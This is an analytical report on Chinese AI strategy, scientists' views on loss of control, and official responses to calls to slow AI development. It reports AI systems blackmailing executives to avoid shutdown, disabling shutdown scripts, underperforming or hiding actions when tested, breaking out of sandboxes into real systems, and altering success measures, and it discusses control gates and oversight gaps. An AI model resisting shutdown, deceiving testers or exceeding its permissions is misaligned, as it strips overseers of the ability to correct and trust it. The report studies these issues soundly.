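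The dates don't fit well either, because BIGAI opened in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's popularity gave the government reason to worry about chatbots. The values in the Tong Test range from bodily needs to the good of the group and are not specifically socialist.

It is also unclear whether Zhu's agent would be easier to control. The Party may well prefer a chatbot that waits for instructions and refuses forbidden subjects to an agent that sets its own goals. An agent that valued "the good of the group" might reach its own view of what that was. The theory remains a reasonable guess about what some officials might find attractive until officials praise BIGAI, in a funding decision or review, for making AI politically reliable.

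### Is China racing to general AI?

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) concludes that China is "not presently racing towards AGI", because its strategy puts long-term development first. The article describes the race between China and the United States as a misleading story, though many American politicians and technology executives repeat it. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. He testified in April, a month after the five-year plan mentioned general AI.

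CSET's *China's Artificial General Intelligence* had replied to similar arguments. Its opening, as quoted by the blog Daily Planet, granted that China was ahead in spreading AI through society, but argued that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". A later CSET report from December 2025 found that China supports embodied AI both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI, according to the summary in CSET's *Peer Watch*.

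CSET's reply is compatible with the claim that China isn't racing. CSET has good evidence that the state supports research towards general AI, but a country can fund that research for decades without hurrying. Racing means giving something up, such as money, caution or other uses of the same chips, to get there first.

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from a Politburo study session on AI that Xi led in April 2025. He urged China to seize the initiative and win the advantage, which Johnson treats as a tacit endorsement of AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* uses Xi's remarks to argue that China puts adoption before AGI, and quotes him on international cooperation, intellectual property and tax incentives. In the passages they quote, Xi mentions neither general AI nor a preferred technical route, so the session can't settle the argument.

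The Wire China's headline also compares a government with companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have been just as open about wanting AGI as their American rivals. If American companies are racing toward AGI, some Chinese companies are trying to do the same with fewer chips. Judging by its published plans, the Chinese state supports research on general AI but puts more effort into applications.

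Both sides also recommend policies. Hannas and colleagues want the US government to fund alternatives to large models and watch Chinese research more closely, which is harder to justify if China isn't seriously pursuing AGI. The Wire China's article presents China's interest in safety as an opportunity for cooperation, but evidence that China is racing to build AGI would weaken that case.

### What budgets and tenders would show

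Spending would be better evidence of officials' views than slogans, and a 2025 draft policy from Zhongguancun Science City, the technology zone in Haidian, is one small example. The draft would allocate up to 300 million yuan a year to disruptive research, including new architectures for large models and brain-inspired intelligence, with at most 30 million for any project. It would also allocate up to 300 million a year to computing subsidies for companies that develop large models, and up to 50 million a year to rewards for data.

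At those limits, the research money would cover ten of the largest projects. The ordinary subsidy would cover half of a company's bill for Chinese-made computing power, up to 20 million yuan (a little under $3 million), although major projects could get more. That would help a young company but pay for very little of a leading model. The zone also wanted to favour companies whose models had many applications. This looks more like a local government's effort to build an industry than a race to general AI. However, the plan is one district's draft, and its figures are maximum amounts rather than actual spending.

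New large-model architectures and brain-inspired AI share the same research fund, so the fund doesn't show how much money goes to routes other than large models. In their 2025 report on Wuhan, Hannas and colleagues say that large models still receive a significant part of China's AI investment, even as state-funded institutes explore embodied alternatives. They would need separate funding figures for each route over several years to show that the state takes those alternatives seriously.

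National records could answer the larger question:

| Record | Would suggest a race | Would suggest applications come first |
|---|---|---|
| Grants from the science ministry | Large sums for general ability, with early deadlines | Sums tied to the needs of particular industries |
| Use of state computing centres | Most chips reserved for a few huge training runs | Most chips shared among many companies and services |
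| Government tenders | Clusters for training leading models | Office assistants, traffic systems and factory robots |
| BIGAI's yearly budget | Fast growth despite few commercial products | Little growth, or money that depends on sales |

The trend in public spending would matter as much as the total. If the state kept increasing money for large training runs while cutting subsidies for ordinary uses of AI, the view that it prefers applications would be hard to defend. Secret military projects might not appear in any of these records, so low public spending wouldn't rule out a race. But a training centre on the scale of the largest American ones would be hard to hide, because it would need hundreds of megawatts of electricity and very large buildings.

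## Chinese scientists on loss of human control and other dangers

Some Chinese scientists worry less about which route leads to general AI than about what happens if someone builds it. They most fear loss of control (失控), where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They also worry about dangers that don't require general AI, such as fraud and cyberattacks.

### The argument for fearing loss of control

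The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems will exceed people in many abilities.
2. Such systems may resist correction.
3. Present methods cannot rule this out.

If all three are true, a company could build a system that nobody can stop, and discover this only once it is running.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. In 2023 Huang Tiejun pointed out that language models already had more general knowledge than any one person, and models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But people don't lose control of a system just because it is more capable than they are. Chess programs beat every human player, and anyone can still switch them off. Greater ability becomes dangerous when the system can also plan, persuade people and act on other computers.

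The second premise can hold even if a machine doesn't hate anyone or fear death. If the machine is pursuing a goal and can see that being switched off would keep it from reaching that goal, avoiding shutdown is useful, whatever the goal is. More money and computing power would be useful for the same reason. This explains why a capable planner might resist correction, but only experiments can show whether real systems do.

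The third premise is that training and testing have limits. Engineers can reward a model for accepting correction, but they can't read its aims directly from its parameters, and they can test it in only a limited number of situations. Ma Xingjun, who studies AI safety at Fudan University, told Zhang Jing (2026) in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* that researchers mostly solve 9,999 cases in 10,000. The remaining case rarely appears but may have serious consequences. At that rate, a service handling ten million tasks a day would encounter 1,000 such cases. Most would not threaten human control, but testers could easily miss the ones that did.

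"Cannot rule this out" is a modest claim that few engineers would deny. The disagreement is over how likely the danger is, how soon it might come, and how much people should give up to avoid it.

### Andrew Yao's shutdown example

Andrew Yao, the dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, warned in June 2025 that large language models pose "existential risks" (生存性风险). According to Fu, he cited a model that sent threatening internal emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down.

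The example closely matches experiments that the American company Anthropic published in May and June 2025. In the June version, a model working as a company's email assistant read messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. DeepSeek's R1 did so in 79%, so the behaviour was not limited to one developer's models.

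The company, the executive and the affair were all fictional. Anthropic's researchers had also put the blackmail material in the model's inbox and deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement. They reported seeing no such behaviour in real use. Anyone who heard only the short version might think that a real executive had received threats.

The experiment shows that 2025 models could devise and use blackmail without being told to, but it doesn't show how often a model would resist shutdown in ordinary work, where it would usually have neither a motive nor material for blackmail.

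Claude Opus 4 apparently behaved better when it recognised that the setting was artificial. According to Anthropic's figures, it resorted to blackmail in only 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that it was being tested, compared with 55% of those in which it wrote that the situation was real. This is evidence against the idea that the model was just playing its part in an obvious piece of fiction, though what a model writes about its beliefs isn't always a reliable guide to why it acts.

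Zhang Jing describes a later case with a real target, in which an OpenAI system found that it could finish a problem sooner by downloading the answer. Several of its agents then worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. This is better evidence than the blackmail test that AI agents will cross limits to complete a task, but weaker evidence about whether they resist shutdown, because nobody was trying to switch them off.

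### Zeng Yi on small errors and great ability

Zeng Yi, the brain-inspired AI researcher, now also heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Fu reports that Zeng was already concerned in June 2023 that general AI would surpass human intelligence. In Huanqiu's *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, an interview looking back on 2025, Zeng describes general AI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, and superintelligence as something close to a living being that surpasses people in every respect.

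His main concern is that alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals match human values, could fail. He thinks a very capable system could amplify even a slight mismatch into a catastrophe. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to reduce complaints. A weak system might lose a few forms, which someone would notice. A very capable one might find ways to stop patients from complaining at all, while the hospital's figures looked good.

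Zeng cites evidence that current language models have deceived people when facing replacement and hidden misconduct when they recognised a test. The second finding matters more for the argument because testing is the main way to check for the first. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a good result is weak evidence that it will behave well otherwise.

Two of his other points are weaker. He says superintelligence would develop its own consciousness, but a machine could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, and tying the danger to consciousness lets people who doubt that machines can be conscious dismiss the danger too. He also says that such a system would inevitably learn from the bad human behaviour recorded online. It would certainly learn what deception is, but whether it tends to deceive also depends on what its later training rewards.

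### Huang Tiejun's "super brain" and his countermeasures

The newsletter Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces Huang Tiejun's views from his 2015 essay about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one by imitating the brain in hardware or software, and he listed the ability to improve itself among its advantages. He hoped it would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and that humanity might eventually merge with it. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that nobody yet knew whether angels or devils would come.

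Six years later, Huang and six co-authors published a paper on technical countermeasures for the risks of general AI. It attributes the danger to models that people can't interpret, algorithms and hardware that aren't reliable, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". In response it proposes:

1. research to understand how AI systems work;
2. methods to align them with human values and keep them under control;
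3. common standards for their architecture, training, data and security.

These headings are sensible, and foreign safety researchers use similar ones, but the details are less convincing. The paper recommends meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, partly because this should make models easier to interpret. One shared mechanism might be easier to study than many separate ones, but Logogram objects that it could also be more abstract and therefore harder to understand.

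The proposal for giving machines values has a bigger gap. Huang and his co-authors suggest evolutionary algorithms, which produce many variants of a set of rules, keep the ones that score best, and repeat the process with those. Reinforcement learning would then help evaluate the rules, so that agents gradually accumulated values. But both methods need a score, which can't be defined unless someone can specify what counts as acting on human values.

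The paper then concedes that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult, and presents emulating a whole brain as the only way to do it. That fits Huang's belief that the brain is a route to general AI, but it is a doubtful safety measure. People often refuse to obey each other even though they have human values, and an emulated person who thought thousands of times faster than anyone else might be very hard to control.

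In 2023 Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that people should build stronger shields and not blunt the spear. He has also called for as much investment in dealing with the risks as in development, though he doubts this is realistic. He has kept his early hopes and still describes general AI as a future "guardian" of human civilisation. He expects it to arrive around 2045, so he may think there is time to build defences.

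### Zhang Hongjiang on the cost of safety

At the Beijing panel in March 2024, Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, said he had heard at a private meeting that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes to safety. In Bit Wise's translation, he asked whether AI developers shouldn't also spend 10% or 15% on safety, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction".

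The nuclear figure is second-hand, and the two industries count safety differently. A reactor that might melt down is useless to its owner, so much of the engineering that makes it safe also makes it work. Similarly, training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach 15% by counting that training as safety research. Zhang's target would mean more if it covered only work, such as trying to detect hidden goals, that a company would not do for commercial reasons.

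His figure is also lower than others proposed in the same circle. In October 2023, Chinese and foreign scientists at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety had asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Zhang may have chosen a number that companies would consider. He was working in venture capital at the time, so his proposal would have raised costs for the kind of company he invested in.

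BAAI, which Zhang chaired and Huang ran, has not followed their advice very far. Logogram finds that it has not been a major producer of AI safety research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has built one of the largest and best AI safety research groups in China under its director, Zhou Bowen. Zhou argues that safety and ability should advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° law" after the line they would make on a graph.

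### Tang Jie on self-improvement

Tang Jie is pursuing recursive self-improvement. Li reported in November 2026 that Tang also warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. When Tang announced Zhipu's server project in September 2026, he said that the engineer's job was changing from solving problems to designing feedback.

The risk is that engineers who design tests for an agent, instead of fixing faults themselves, may know only that a repair passed and not understand how it works. This is safe if the tests are good, but the people in charge gradually lose the knowledge they would need to notice a bad test.

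Zhipu plans to go further. According to ifeng, the next GLM model will train in environments that the previous model built. Agents will write the programs that verify the answers, other models will help review the training data, and people will inspect samples. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tang's warning about oversight therefore applies to his own company.

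In July he favored a different remedy. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, quotes him as arguing that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, and Zhipu releases such models, so he had a commercial reason to object. Openness lets outsiders examine a model, as Zhang Hongjiang had also noted. But outsiders can also remove its safety training, and a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Publishing a finished model also reveals little about how an earlier model helped to train it, and the risk to oversight arises during that training.

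### Five levels and four checks

The most detailed Chinese proposal for controlling self-improvement came from an unsigned newspaper column, not from a ministry or a laboratory. The Economic Observer's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), published that July, starts from an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ resistance to improvement

Optimisation power is the skilled effort and resources spent on making the system more intelligent. If AI supplies most of that effort, in proportion to its ability, and resistance to improvement stays the same, a system twice as able improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If resistance also doubles, the speed stays constant. According to the column, resistance is likely to rise as the easy improvements run out and data, chips and electricity become scarce, so a self-improving system need not produce an intelligence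 explosion.

The column also responds to the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks engineers can make AI safe gradually, as they did with aircraft. It compares this approach to raising a dam whenever the water rises. That works while the water rises slowly and someone is watching, but AI self-improvement could make dangers appear faster and leave fewer people able to notice them.

Full self-improvement, on the column's definition, has five steps. The AI finds its own weaknesses, proposes changes, makes them, judges the results, and begins another round with less human help. No public case met that standard in July. The column proposes stricter rules as AI takes over more of the process:

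| Level | What the AI does | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research and coding | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed target | Isolated operation and stored logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and alters structures | Limits on resources and permissions; outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
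| 5 | Completes the whole loop | No unsupervised development; top-level security and joint international assessment |

The four checks, which the column calls gates (闸门), are meant to stop one system from completing the loop alone. The ability gate limits what the system may change in itself and what original research it may do. The resource gate controls its access to key resources such as computing power. The evaluation gate prevents the system that proposes a change from also deciding whether the change worked. The deployment gate requires people to approve every major change before it takes effect.

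Zhipu's server project would probably fall at level 2 because engineers set the target, although the agent formed its own guesses about what caused faults. The engineers built the tests, as the evaluation gate requires, and reviewed risky changes, as the deployment gate requires. The plan for the next GLM would be harder to approve because models from one family would set the exercises, attempt them and help mark them, while people would check only samples.

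In Ma Xingjun's experiments on self-improvement, an AI sometimes reported that it had finished a task when it had instead altered the measure of success. An outside evaluator could catch this only if the system could not edit the evaluator's tests. A second model with similar training might miss the same errors, so separating the steps works best when the evaluator differs substantially from the system it checks.

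A manager could approve every change at the deployment gate without controlling any of them. Ma says that when code becomes very complex and reports very long, people can't review them and have to ask the AI, whose answers they may not be able to trust. The column also gives no way to measure when AI does "most" of a company's research, which decides who needs a licence.

To give companies reasons to comply, the column also proposes logs that nobody can alter, prompt reports of anomalies, real access for outside examiners, named people who bear responsibility, and liability insurance that matches the level. An insurer would lose money by underestimating the risk, but insurance would be little use against a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

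A second Chinese five-level scale appeared in September. According to 爱范儿's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua, ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory sorted self-improving systems from L1 to L5 by autonomy. The levels on the two scales are not interchangeable.

### Statements signed with foreign scientists

Yao and Zhang Yaqin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute at Tsinghua, lists five meetings, each of which produced a joint statement:

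| Meeting | Main requests or warnings |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration and audits of powerful models; a third of research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Treat AI safety as a "global public good"; prepare jointly for emergencies |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety before release; international limits that others can verify |
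| London, April 2026 | Joint defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and misuse of biology |

The Beijing statement bears most directly on Tang's plans. One of its red lines is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The others concern AI systems that seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. Zhipu's server agent had human approval, so it didn't cross the red line on self-improvement. To comply, a model that trained itself fully would need human approval for much more than the occasional risky change.

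Bit Wise reports that Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, attended the Beijing meeting. The concern therefore reached at least one large AI company, although Li's attendance doesn't commit ByteDance to anything. IDAIS, the dialogues' own site, names Geoffrey Hinton and Yao as the leading participants in Shanghai, where the subject was AI whose goals differ from what people intend.

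The signatories at the London meeting warned of a nearer danger, that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year. This danger comes from people using a capable tool with bad intentions, and it doesn't depend on the machine having goals of its own.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, also organised by the Future of Life Institute, went further than the dialogues. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed it, along with Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Both Huanqiu and Fudan University describe it as a call to pause, which sounds milder than the original because a pause usually has an end date. The ban would last until both conditions were met, which might never happen.

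### How beliefs about the route affect beliefs about danger

Scientists who agree about large models can disagree completely about the danger. The table places several of them by their public statements up to late 2026:

| | Fears loss of control | Thinks control feasible, or the fear exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Expects general AI mainly from large models | Zhang Hongjiang, Tang Jie | Zhou Bowen |
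| Thinks general AI needs something more, or something else | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi, Zhang Bo | Song-Chun Zhu |

Some of these placements are uncertain. Tang warns about oversight but evidently thinks the risk is manageable enough to continue. Zhou is in the right-hand column because his 45° law makes sense only if safety research can keep up, and in the top row because his laboratory's main safety work involves training ordinary large models. Yao is not in the table because his warning doesn't show which route he expects.

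Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China and the dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI, thinks deep learning is too unreliable and opaque, and that AI needs to combine it with explicit knowledge. He sees danger in these weaknesses. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control only when robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that engineers can't make neural networks behave dependably, not that machines were resisting shutdown. His immediate concerns were bias and fraud using faked images and voices. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he benefits when customers share those concerns.

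Zhu has similar doubts but draws the opposite conclusion. He treats talk of extinction largely as marketing for large models and would build values into his own agents. But if he succeeded, those agents would set their own goals, which is what makes the second premise plausible. His criticism of language models gives him a reason to be calm about the next few years of scaling, but not about a different design that works.

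Pursuing general AI by a route other than large language models could make control harder. Developers can read the reasoning that language models write out and use human preferences to train the models' behaviour. Those methods might not work on a network of spiking neurons that doesn't reason in words. People who think scaling language models will lead to general AI have reason to expect the danger sooner, but from the kind of system that safety researchers know best.

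ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that Chinese scientists generally don't expect self-improvement to be a rapid explosion driven by software alone. A slower process would give people more chances to notice mistakes, provided they kept checking.

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in general AI but not in superintelligence, and suspects that this affects how they see the risk. That would make sense, since a machine about as clever as its operators looks easier to supervise than one that is much cleverer. But Alibaba's Wu Yongming and Tang both expect superintelligence, so neither can assume that AI will stay at a level people know how to manage.

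## The Chinese government on AI risk and on calls to slow down

China's leaders say that people must stay in control of AI, but in September 2026 the government dismissed an American call to slow the technology's development. The two positions are compatible if officials think safeguards can keep up, or if they think American companies want a slowdown mainly to protect their lead. Officials may also see little to fear because they don't expect large models to become general AI, but they have not given this as a reason for dismissing the call.

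### Xi Jinping on human control

Xi Jinping set the government's official position when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to a Xinhua commentary published two days later, he said AI should be a tool people can trust, and that countries must ensure it "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). He called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to achieve this.

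Xi also compared AI to a legendary horse that covers a thousand li in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. The comparison leaves open what to do if AI can't advance both fast and steadily. Xi wanted measures against loss of control to improve promptly as the technology advances.

Two days later, Song-Chun Zhu gave a speech that played down the danger of human extinction. He did not directly contradict Xi, because Xi had not mentioned extinction in the passages Xinhua quoted. But Zhu was clearly not repeating the official message to take risk more seriously.

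### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration of China. His ministry catches spies and guards against threats to the Party's rule. The financial site JRJ reprinted his six risks in order:

| | Risk | Chen's main examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | "Hostile forces" use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict |
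| 2 | Cyberattacks | New American models find software flaws quickly and make attacks cheaper |
| 3 | Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies collect data with AI; Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign AI products |
| 4 | Unequal technological development | Leading countries hold others back with export controls, industry standards and closed systems |
| 5 | Social governance | Opaque algorithms amplify bias; responsibility for automated decisions is unclear; laws lag behind |
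| 6 | War | AI helps armies combine intelligence, identify targets and make decisions |

Loss of human control is not one of the six. The nearest example comes under spying and leaks, where Chen warns that someone could remotely take over the permissions of a "lobster" tool (a nickname for OpenClaw and similar agents that became popular in early 2026). The owner would then lose control to another person rather than to the agent itself.

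In most of Chen's examples, the danger comes from an opponent, such as a foreign spy, a hacker or a government that blocks exports, so an AI system that resisted correction on its own would not fit easily among them. The fifth risk is the main exception, because biased or unaccountable decisions can do harm without an opponent.

Chen put political security first. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him as calling the misuse of AI for propaganda "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". His ranking is good evidence of what his ministry fears most, but weaker evidence of how the whole government ranks the risks, because the first three are largely his ministry's responsibility and a health minister would probably have put a different risk first.

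Chen's remedies include closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and laws specific to AI. None of these would limit the size of the models a company may train or how quickly it may train new ones. He also wants more research on chips and basic software, which would help Chinese companies develop AI faster.

Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement" (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). A baseline is a minimum, so it gives officials a reason to stop a project that falls below it but no reason to slow one that meets it. The phrase doesn't define that minimum.

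### What the governance framework says about loss of control

The day after Chen's essay appeared, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which addresses loss of control much more directly than the essay does. The framework is guidance, not law, but it has official weight. TC260 prepared it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and had issued earlier versions in 2024 and 2025.

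In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what people can predict and control.

One of the framework's five principles is about preventing loss of control. It names agents that act outside their instructions as a prominent risk and repeats Xi's July wording about human control almost exactly. Another passage calls for work on internationally agreed rules for "catastrophic risks" from AI.

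The most specific material comes under "behaviour that departs from expectations". TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safety measures, deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives three kinds of example, which TC260 attributes to industry reports:

- A model told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task.
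- A model that noticed it was being tested did worse on purpose or concealed what it had done.
- A model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment and into a real outside system.

These match the evidence that Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and other scientists cite in their own warnings. TC260 concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether people can control AI, interrupt it and test it reliably. If the tests are unreliable, a regulator can't be sure that a model is above Chen's baseline.

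TC260 also distinguishes attackers who use AI from agents that attack on their own. It describes agents that start with a legitimate task, break the rules to complete it, and in the process plan and carry out an attack on a computer system. It says this could, in serious cases, cause widespread incidents without warning.

An official at the Cyberspace Administration had already raised the subject on 1 September. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, named five risks at a press conference, as reported in Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang said recent incidents at several technology giants showed that "extreme loss of control" (极端失控) needed a high degree of vigilance. The three statements, made within two weeks of each other, put the risks in different places:

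| | First item | Loss of human control | Foreign technology restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Lihong, 1 September | Technical weaknesses of AI models | In the second of five risks | Fifth |
| Chen Yixin, 13 September | Political security | Not among the six | Fourth |
| TC260, 14 September | Invented facts in a model's output | A separate principle, and examples in several categories | Among supply-chain risks |

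TC260's list sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology itself, in its use, or in its wider effects on society, so its order is not a ranking by severity. The risk of a model inventing facts comes first only because the list starts with faults inside the model. The severity of a risk depends on the setting, how capable the system is and how widely people use it, and the response is supposed to match that severity.

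### How officials weigh control, politics and growth

TC260 does not say whether political security or human control should come first if the two conflict. It asks for prompt action against risks to people's legal rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The placement of human survival and development at the end of that list is weak evidence that TC260 gives them the lowest priority.

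More often, the two aims appear side by side. Under model safety, TC260 warns about users who trick a model into producing illegal information, which in China includes political speech that the Party forbids. In the next item, it warns about models that deceive their testers.

The term *anquan* covers both blocking forbidden subjects and keeping AI under human control. A company could therefore correctly report an improvement in *anquan* after building a better filter for forbidden subjects, even though the filter would not stop an agent from disabling a shutdown script. Officials would need separate test results for the two to know whether human control had improved.

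Chinese officials have not clearly ranked growth and safety either. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority", but calls preventing risk the starting point and purpose of its work. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster's site, describes the approach as giving development and safety equal weight. None of these statements settles what should happen when a company has to delay a valuable model to make it safer.

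Officials also admit gaps in the safeguards. Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre told reporters that regular professional testing urgently needed strengthening, including tests of safety guardrails and tests for contaminated training data and hidden weaknesses in open-source components. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies test themselves, outside bodies check the results, and regulators make spot checks. That could work well, but the outside bodies would need the tests that Wang said were lacking.

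### The September call and Beijing's reply

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Anthropic had disclosed three days earlier that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during security tests.

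Amodei wanted a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require cooperation with China. But he also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", as quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), and he continued to support export controls on advanced chips.

Chen Yixin's essay appeared the next day, and TC260's framework the day after that. Neither is likely to have been a reply to Amodei. A committee that consults research institutes and companies can't produce a long framework over a weekend, and InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing of Chen's essay with the American calls. The two texts are therefore probably better evidence of official thinking about danger than replies to an American proposal would be.

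Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied at a press conference on 14 September that all parties should jointly promote open and inclusive AI development. He added that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

Guo called for development. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reasonably infers from this that China refused to slow down, but Guo did not say so. He gave no technical argument and said nothing about large models, general AI or whether people could lose control.

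The Chinese wording is also less specific than the English. In Xinhua's Chinese report, Guo objects to people "spreading various threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事). In the headline, these narratives are about the threat from AI, but his own phrase could equally refer to the threat from China, which would fit the words about confrontation and competition that follow. Foreign readers who saw only "fear-mongering" could easily think he was dismissing the danger of AI itself, though TC260 published its examples of models resisting shutdown on the same day.

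### State media and the charge of containment

The Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, covered both subjects that evening. Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, listed the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed and treated them as real. Xin Qiang, an American studies specialist at Fudan University, argued that Washington was setting safety aside because it wanted to contain China. The article's main point was that a country could win the AI race and still suffer from the risks.

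Two days later, the same newspaper was much more skeptical of the companies' account. Qi (2026) wrote in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that American companies that wanted to slow down and American officials who didn't both aimed to contain China and preserve American dominance. Li Yong, a researcher at a trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a packaged story that protected investors' interests. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

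Amodei had made this charge easy to believe by asking for tighter chip controls in the same letter. But a proposal can reduce a danger even if the person making it is acting out of self-interest.

Ma's prediction has not held up well, since Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their own work without waiting for China. On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, and Altman said OpenAI had also slowed its internal work. Anthropic used some of the delay to better protect its model weights, which also helps keep them from competitors, so commercial caution and safety are hard to separate.

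The American government wasn't offering a slowdown either. The day before Guo spoke, President Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China in AI, and on 15 September the speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium. If Beijing had accepted Amodei's idea that week, it would have made a promise to three company heads whose government disagreed with them.

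Trump, who had also called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax", was due to discuss AI with Xi in Washington at the end of the month. The News International reported that analysts were highly sceptical about the meeting. Both governments had said that development should continue, so an agreement to warn each other about accidents would be easier to reach than one to slow down. A warning agreement would require each side to admit when something had gone wrong, but not to train models more slowly or to trust the other's motives very far.

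### The Hong Kong forum

Some of China's best-connected AI specialists gave a fuller answer on 2 December at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The South China Morning Post reported the discussion the next day, and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that report. Two days before the panel, Amodei and Altman had published new essays on the pace of AI. Amodei proposed a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for new capabilities, and powers for an American safety body to block unsafe advances.

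Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a large research centre in Shenzhen, and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another." He thought regulation should make AI trustworthy without holding back progress.

Gao then made an exception, accepting restrictions on systems that can go beyond their original design limits or change their own objectives. Those are close to the systems that worry Amodei, and a company that let a model redesign its successor might well fall under the exception. Their disagreement may therefore be about timing. Amodei wants to slow down before anyone builds such a system, while Gao wants to restrict systems that already have these abilities, which someone would first have to discover.

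Xue Lan, the panel's moderator, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set for it. If he is right, Gao's rule could take effect too late. For the rule to work as intended, regulators would need to test models during training and halt it at the first sign of trouble.

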